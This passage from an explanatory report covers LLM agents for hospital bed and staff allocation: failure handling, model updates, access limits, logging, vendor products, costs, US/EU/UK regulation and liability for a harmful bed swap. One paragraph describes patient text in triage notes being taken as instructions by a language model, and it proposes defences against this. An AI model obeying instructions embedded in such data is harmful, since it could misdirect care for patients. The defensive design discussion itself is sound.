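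Forecasting tolerates delay much better than allocation does. The discharge predictions in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* update every morning, and a model described by Gibson and Izrailov scores patients once a day, at 9.59 a.m. An entry made 13 minutes late hardly affects a prediction about the next 48 hours. A hospital's data may therefore support good forecasts but arrive too slowly for allocation.

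### When a feed or the model stops

When a data feed fails, the missing messages can be mistaken for a lack of patients. If patients arrive at random at an average of six an hour, an hour without an arrival message happens by chance only 0.25% of the time, so it is good evidence that the feed has failed. At 4 a.m., when the average is two an hour, it happens 14% of the time and is much weaker evidence. Having each feed send a test message every minute is more reliable, because a missing test message always means a fault.

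The right response depends on what has failed:

| Failure | What the system should do | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Run the solver or priority rule on coded fields, and treat isolation as "unknown" for every unread note | Read the notes for isolation needs |
| Roster | Stop recommending staff moves and any bed that depends on staffing | Confirm nurse numbers by telephone |
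| Bed board | Freeze all recommendations and bookings | Allocate by hand |

Freezing also has to cover unfinished actions. The software should cancel requests waiting for approval, since the facts behind them may be out of date. It should also list any beds it is holding and any moves already under way.

Staff need that list in a form they can use immediately. At 2 a.m., it might be one page showing the four waiting patients with their needs and hours waited, the two free beds with the time someone last confirmed each one, and a note that a porter is on the way to one of the patients. Ordinary code should produce the page, because the LLM may have failed. The code should save a copy every 15 minutes to a computer that works without the network and has its own printer.

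Such failures may be more common than a hospital would expect from a supplier's figures. If the system needs four services that each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, all four will be working at once only 98% of the time, and the full system will be unavailable for about 14 hours a month.

A hospital can rehearse an outage by having the charge nurse run the department from the printed page for two hours, on both day and night shifts, and recording how long the first bed assignment takes. The rehearsal should include the restart, when someone must enter the patient moves made during the outage and check the board before recommendations resume. A named person on the shift should also be able to turn the system off. *Epic UGM 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Healthcare IT Leaders, argues that a charge nurse shouldn't have to file a support ticket to stop an agent at 2 a.m.

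### Model updates and local hosting

A supplier can change how the system behaves even if the hospital changes nothing. The web page for GE HealthCare's *CareIntellect for Operations* lists "immediate access to new features" among the benefits of its cloud service. For an allocation system, this could mean that the model reading triage notes is no longer the one the hospital tested.

The contract should name the exact model version and require enough notice before the supplier withdraws it for the hospital to test the replacement. The hospital can run both versions on the same 500 triage notes, using answers that nurses have already checked. It should compare which notes each version misreads as well as how many. For example, the old version might misread ten notes and the new one eight, including six that the old version read correctly. If all six errors concern patients' need for isolation,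 the hospital may not want the update, despite the lower total. A version that passes should run in silent mode beside the old one before replacing it.

A hospital has more control over a model it hosts locally. It downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and runs the model on its own machines, so the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Patient notes can also stay inside the hospital. But the hospital needs suitable hardware, a spare machine and people who can repair both at night. Small models that run on modest hardware may be too weak for the job, as the smaller model in the opening-hours experiment was.

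Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) describes applications that run inside a hospital's own environment and work with any model. A hospital could therefore choose a model it can keep unchanged, but it should still ask who decides when to update the application.

### Access, patient text and logs

Least-privilege access means that each part of the system can do only what its job requires. For example, the part that reads triage notes doesn't need to book beds, and the part that books beds doesn't need access to psychiatric notes or billing and shouldn't be able to discharge anyone. Healthcare IT Leaders warn that a service account with overly broad access can repeat a single error.

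Patients' own words also enter the system, through check-in forms or a nurse's quotation in a triage note. A language model receives both these words and its instructions as text, so it may mistake one for the other. Labelling patient text as data helps, but limiting what the model can do after reading it is a stronger safeguard. The model that reads patient text could have no tools and return only fixed values, such as "yes", "no" or "unknown" for isolation, along with the words that support each value. Ordinary code would reject any other output. Text in a note could still lead to a wrong value, which the bed manager can check, but it couldn't directly trigger a booking.

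The log should let an investigator reconstruct a decision months later. Healthcare IT Leaders recommend an audit trail that covers the agent's actions, the data behind them and any human approval or correction. For an LLM system, the log should also record the model version, the instructions and the exact output, because running the same model again may give a different answer. These logs contain patients' details, so they should have their own access limits. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the logs.

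### What suppliers offer in late 2026

The GE HealthCare product, which is for forecasting, went on sale in September 2026. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Duke Health in North Carolina and The Queen's Health Systems in Honolulu will be the first to implement it. One machine-learning model forecasts patient numbers, staffing constraints and boarding times up to 72 hours ahead. Another predicts each patient's day of discharge and updates hourly. The software also gives charge nurses and unit managers a ranked list of suggested actions. A Friday forecast that medical beds will run short on Sunday could help a matron open more, but it wouldn't help her decide who should get the side room tonight.

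GE HealthCare's outcome figures come from an earlier product, Command Center, according to footnotes on the product page. Duke and Queen's agreed to help develop the new software (GE HealthCare, 2025), so a favourable report from either would not be independent. GE HealthCare's *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens* describes a feature that answers plain-language questions about ED pressure, but this feature is still in development and not for sale.

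Scale AI launched five applications on 16 November, mostly for paperwork. Four of them summarise records, draft reports, sort safety incidents and suggest tests for a clinician to review. The fifth matches referrals to appointments by urgency, room and equipment, so it allocates planned visits rather than ED beds.

Epic, which has 43.7% of the market for acute-care records software, is releasing a tool called Agent Factory that lets hospital staff build agents without writing code. Early adopters already use it, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that it will be widely available in 2027. The examples so far also involve paperwork. In Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026), agents at one health system prepare pharmacy and infusion charts, while another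 uses AI summaries of patients' stays. Epic says those summaries save about 20 hours a week, but Fierce Healthcare, also citing Epic, attributes the same saving to an agent that summarises transfer requests, so it is unclear what the hospital measured. Epic is separately introducing a staff-scheduling module called Teamwork.

An outside company could build an allocation agent on Epic only if Epic gave it access to the functions the agent needs. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes connections that let Epic's agents act in other companies' software. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*), but it has not said which functions they will be able to use. If they can read the bed board but can't book a bed, approval mode won't work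 through these connections. Missing functions can also reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues' agents had to work out appointments from raw schedules instead of using a scheduling tool, performance fell by up to 75.9 percentage points.

Products that do allocate beds are at an earlier stage or have little public evidence behind them. *From Empty Beds to Intelligent Spaces* (Rakshan, 2026), published on Acuvate's website, describes two agents that the company markets. One recommends a bed, and the other checks that it is ready and seeks approval. At Johns Hopkins, four physicians are developing BedIQ, which scores available inpatient beds for an ED patient and sends the best one to a clinician for one-click approval. BedIQ is a prototype, with a pilot planned at one hospital. Its designers hope to automate about 75% of routine moves, but they also say that beds marked available are often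 unavailable. *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HonorHealth and the software company Qventus are developing autonomous "AI teammates" for hospital operations.

### The cost for one department

A cycle every five minutes means 288 cycles a day. Suppose the model's supplier charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. These are illustrative prices, since real ones differ between models and change often. The bill then depends mostly on the design:

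| Design | Tokens per cycle | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 | 11,000 | $13 | $4,700 |
| Five agents each read 20,000 and write 2,000, three times | 330,000 | $389 | $142,000 |
| 30 patients at OpenManus's rate per diagnostic interview | 5.1 million | $4,380 | $1.6 million |

The last row prices every token as input, but output tokens cost more, so the true figure would be higher. For comparison, the actual bill in the Indian outpatient study was 0.43 cents per patient. At that rate, regrading 30 patients in every cycle would cost about $13,500 a year.

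With the cheapest design, people cost far more than the model. The other figures below are also assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One agent | $4,700 |
| Integration | $450,000 to build, spread over five years | $90,000 |
| Maintenance | Half an engineer's post | $75,000 |
| Clinical review | 200 recommendations a day, 90 seconds each, at $60 an hour | $110,000 |

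The total cost is about $280,000, excluding licence fees, training and trials, and the model accounts for less than 2% of it. A cheaper model would therefore save very little, and would cost more overall if nurses spent even a few more minutes a day correcting its extra mistakes. With five agents, the model's share rises to about a third.

The savings are harder to estimate. The BedIQ team counts 207,275 boarding hours a year at its hospital, equal to about 24 patients boarding around the clock, and puts the resulting losses at $16 million, or $77 per boarding hour. The team claims that cutting boarding by 30 to 60 minutes per patient would be worth $3 million to $7 million a year to a hospital. But at $77 an hour, a hospital admitting 33 patients a day from its ED would gain only about $465,000 a year from a 30-minute cut. The team's larger figure includes extra admissions and fewer diversions,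 which a hospital would see only if it had the staff to treat the additional patients.

It may be hard to tell whether the software caused an improvement. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) reviews hospital command centres that use AI and lists difficulty in attributing financial returns as one of their limits. If a hospital opens a new ward in the same year that it installs the agents, its accounts won't show which of the two shortened the wait for a bed.

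## Regulation and responsibility for harm

The budget for one department also leaves out regulatory approval. Whether a system needs approval depends mainly on its purpose. Software that helps run a hospital faces fewer rules than software that influences an individual patient's care, and an allocation system can do both in the same cycle.

### Running a hospital or treating a patient

Which laws matter most depends on what the agent does. A forecast that 96% of medical beds will be full tomorrow concerns no particular patient. A recommended roster for tomorrow night names nurses instead of patients, so employment and staffing laws matter more than medical device law. Hospitals have always treated bed management as administration, but ranking the four patients waiting for a bed at 2 a.m. also affects their care if their symptoms determine how long each waits in a crowded ED.

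| Function | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast occupancy | Probably not a medical device | Probably not high-risk | Probably not a medical device |
| Recommend a roster | Probably not a device, but state staffing laws apply | High-risk if it assigns tasks by nurses' behaviour or traits | Probably not a device |
| Rank named patients for a bed | Depends on the data it analyses and how urgent the decision is | High-risk if it counts as emergency triage | A device if it has a medical purpose |

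### American device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The Act's examples, reproduced in the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), include admissions, appointment schedules and business analytics. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* adds software that manages doctors' shifts or that schedules "hospital rooms or bed spaces", provided it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

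The forecast and the roster fit this exclusion well. The ranking fits if it orders patients by hours since the bed request and matches them to rooms by sex and isolation needs, but it fits less well if it analyses vital signs to judge who can safely wait. In the same list, the FDA treats software that prioritises patients' information on a multi-patient display as a device function, because it analyses or interprets laboratory results or other data from medical devices.

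A ranking that falls outside the administrative exclusion might still qualify for another one, which covers clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains its four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

| Criterion | How a bed ranking might fare |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | One set of triage vital signs is generally acceptable, but hourly oxygen readings are not |
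| It works from medical information about the patient or sound medical references | Triage notes and a reported swab result probably qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing their judgement | A registered nurse counts as a health professional, but an unlicensed bed coordinator doesn't. Booking a bed without asking anyone would fail |
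| It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Urgent decisions fail |

The last criterion is the hardest to meet in an ED. The FDA does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under this criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to check the reasoning. It also notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that helps choose between two patients who have already waited eight hours for a ward bed might meet the criterion, but software that helps decide who gets the last heart monitor probably wouldn't.

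None of the 32 examples of device software in the FDA guidance ranks patients for a ward bed. The closest is an algorithm that indicates whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre, which the FDA considers a device even though it works from a radiologist's written findings. Urgency can also change how the FDA treats software. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to enforce them when the software recommends one for acute back pain after an injury.

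A screen that shows a prioritised list of options meets the third criterion more easily than one that gives an instruction to book one bed. However, the FDA will generally not object to a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The agency also recommends a plain-language account of how the software works and a warning about missing data. A solver with written weights could follow this advice more easily than a debate between agents, whose stated reasons may not explain the result.

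This guidance could change again. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022. Critics thought the 2022 guidance imposed unnecessary conditions, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The current guidance is not binding, unlike the statute, which lets the FDA regulate excluded software as a device if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

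Suppliers have to classify each function of a product separately. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire, has them start again for each additional function. In a multi-agent system, the agent that grades patients could therefore be a medical device even if the agent that plans staffing is not.

### Emergency care duties and nurse ratios

Hospitals have other legal duties that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986, a hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an ED must offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes and asks for care. If the examination finds an emergency, the hospital must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. It may not delay either step to ask about insurance.

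These duties strictly limit what the system may do. Software may influence the order in which patients are seen, but it must never remove someone from the queue because of a low acuity level, since assigning a level is not a screening examination. The simplest way to keep insurance status out of the ranking is to withhold it from the agents. A hospital that lacks staff or space may ask ambulances to go elsewhere, but if one arrives on its property anyway, the hospital must screen the patient.

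EMTALA's duties generally end once the hospital admits a patient in good faith, even if the patient then boards in the ED. They would no longer cover the four patients in the 2 a.m. example, though ordinary negligence law would. EMTALA still covers the people in the waiting room who can't get a treatment space because those four patients are still in the ED.

Some states also limit the number of patients per nurse. California allows at most four patients per nurse in an ED, two if they are critically ill, and five on a medical or surgical ward. The limit applies at all times, including meal breaks, and hospitals may not average it across a ward. The example hospital, which allows eight patients per nurse, would break California law on both wards before moving anyone:

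| Ward after the recommended moves | Patients | Nurses in the plan | Nurses California requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| Surgical | 22 | 3 | 5 |

Unlike California's rule, Oregon's rule for EDs allows an average of four patients per nurse over a 12-hour shift, with never more than five at once and a separate limit for trauma patients. A rule checker for either state needs each nurse's current patient assignments, and one for Oregon also needs a running average for the shift. If no plan satisfies the law, the software should report this instead of choosing the plan that breaks the law least.

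### The European Union's AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An agent that sets acuity levels on arrival clearly fits this description. A system that ranks admitted patients for ward beds might not, because those patients have already been triaged, but a regulator could reasonably see the ranking as a second triage.

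The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give examples to help with classification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, though national regulators are expected to follow the guidelines.

The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A supplier that relies on this exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health. A system that ranks named patients by clinical need would therefore probably not qualify.

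Rostering software can also be high-risk because Annex III covers AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. This probably includes software that sends a nurse to the busiest area because her records show that she discharges patients quickly, but not software that only applies shift rules and checks qualifications. The hospital would have to tell staff and their representatives before using the first kind.

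For high-risk systems, the main duties relevant here are:

| Duty | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Logging | Build in automatic records of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the training, competence and authority to do so |

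The Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change. Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

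#### Overlap with medical device law

Software with a medical purpose is also a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body usually has to assess it, and this requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) states that emergency triage tools that qualify as devices must comply with both laws.

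Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a supplier in this position follows the assessment procedure in device law. A triage tool that is also a device fits both descriptions in the new timetable, so its supplier would be wise to work towards the earlier date. The regulation also creates separate technical codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. Notified bodies must use these codes when they apply for authorisation, so a supplier of LLM agents should check early that its chosen body is authorised to assess them.

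These rules may apply even if the product is called an efficiency tool. The European Union has narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only improves efficiency does not have a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, as sending a heart patient to a bed without a monitor would.

### British device law and NHS safety standards

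Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

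In England, two NHS standards apply to health software that affects patient care, even if it is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the software. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The two standards divide the work of controlling a hazard between the manufacturer and the hospital. For example, the software might show a dirty side room as clean. The manufacturer might control this hazard by blocking old data, and the hospital by having the ward confirm that the room is ready. If the hospital later moves from advisory to approval mode, its safety officer would have to reassess the hazard, because the bed manager would no longer make the booking herself.

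England has no legal nurse-to-patient ratio. Laws in Wales and Scotland require health services to work out suitable staffing levels but do not set a fixed number, so a rule checker there would use each service's own figure.

### A bed swap that goes wrong

Suppose the man with chest pain still needs a monitored bed at 3 a.m. The system recommends giving him the bed of a 66-year-old man who had a heart attack three days ago, and moving the older man to a bed without a monitor. The bed manager approves. At 5 a.m. a nurse finds the older man unconscious with a dangerous heart rhythm. He survives with brain damage.

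In a negligence claim, his lawyers would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the injury. The result would depend on why the swap happened:

| What an investigation finds | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|
| The software misread "monitor until cardiology review" as "reviewed by cardiology" | The supplier, and the hospital if it had not tested the software properly |
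| The ward never entered the cardiologist's instruction | The hospital |
| The hospital had rewritten the prompt and not repeated the tests | The hospital |
| The instruction was on the screen, and the bed manager had time to read it but didn't | The bed manager, with the hospital liable as her employer |
| She had 40 requests an hour and no deputy | The hospital |
| Everyone followed a reasonable plan, and the deterioration was unforeseeable | Possibly nobody |

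More than one row can apply at once, and a court can divide the damages. A contract between the hospital and the supplier may settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't remove the patient's right to sue. Employed nurses rarely pay damages themselves, though they may have to answer to their professional regulator. American physicians are often not hospital employees, so patients commonly sue them separately.

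Refusing the swap would also have carried a risk. If the man with chest pain had died without a monitor, his family could have asked why the bed manager rejected a sound recommendation. The swap's benefit to the man with chest pain doesn't cancel the older man's claim, but it may help show that the decision was reasonable.

#### Whether the swap caused the injury

Even a careless swap leads to damages only if it caused harm. Suppose 70% of patients with this heart rhythm recover fully if staff respond at once, but only 20% do if the response is 20 minutes late. Out of 100 patients who get a late response, 80 suffer harm, and 30 of them would have suffered it anyway. The chance that a prompt response would have saved a patient who was harmed is therefore

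(80 − 30) / 80 = 62.5%

In England, the claimant must normally show that the failure more likely than not caused the injury, so this would be enough. If only 55% recovered after a prompt response, the figure would fall to 44% and the claim would probably fail. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Without a monitor, there is no record of when the abnormal rhythm began, which makes causation harder to prove.

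#### Claims against the supplier

American courts disagree on whether software is a "product" subject to strict liability, under which a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses.

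#### Related rulings and enforcement

Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, lists unclear accountability among the barriers to using AI in hospitals. Three cases give some guidance, although none is about AI that allocates beds or staff.

In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. The ruling shows that an administrative task can carry a duty of care to patients. Although the case did not involve AI, it may also be relevant to hospitals that display waiting times estimated by software.

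Texas's attorney general reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The state had alleged that the company's claims of a very low error rate were probably inaccurate. A supplier of bed allocation software could face similar action if it claimed a rate of severe errors that its testing couldn't support.

In the third case, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut short payment for care after hospital stays. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let the contract claims go ahead.

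### Records needed to settle responsibility

An investigator of the bed swap would need the system's log and several records that the software doesn't create:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the software know? | The data it read, with the times of each event and entry |
| Why did it recommend the swap? | The model version, instructions, outputs and rule checks |
| What did the bed manager know? | A copy of her screen, including the alternatives and warnings it displayed |
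| Could she have checked it? | The time she spent on the request, the number of others waiting and her duties that hour |
| Was the risk foreseeable? | Test results, hazard logs and reports of similar errors |
| Did the swap cause the injury? | Observations and nursing notes from before and after the move, and the time staff responded |

The hospital should save what the software displayed as well as what it stored, because the database may contain a cardiologist's instruction that the bed manager would have had to open two more pages to see.

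The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for negligence claims. In England, an adult usually has three years to start a claim, counted from the injury or from when they learned of it. A child's three years start at 18, and there may be no time limit for someone whose brain damage leaves them unable to manage a claim. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before the older man's family found a lawyer.
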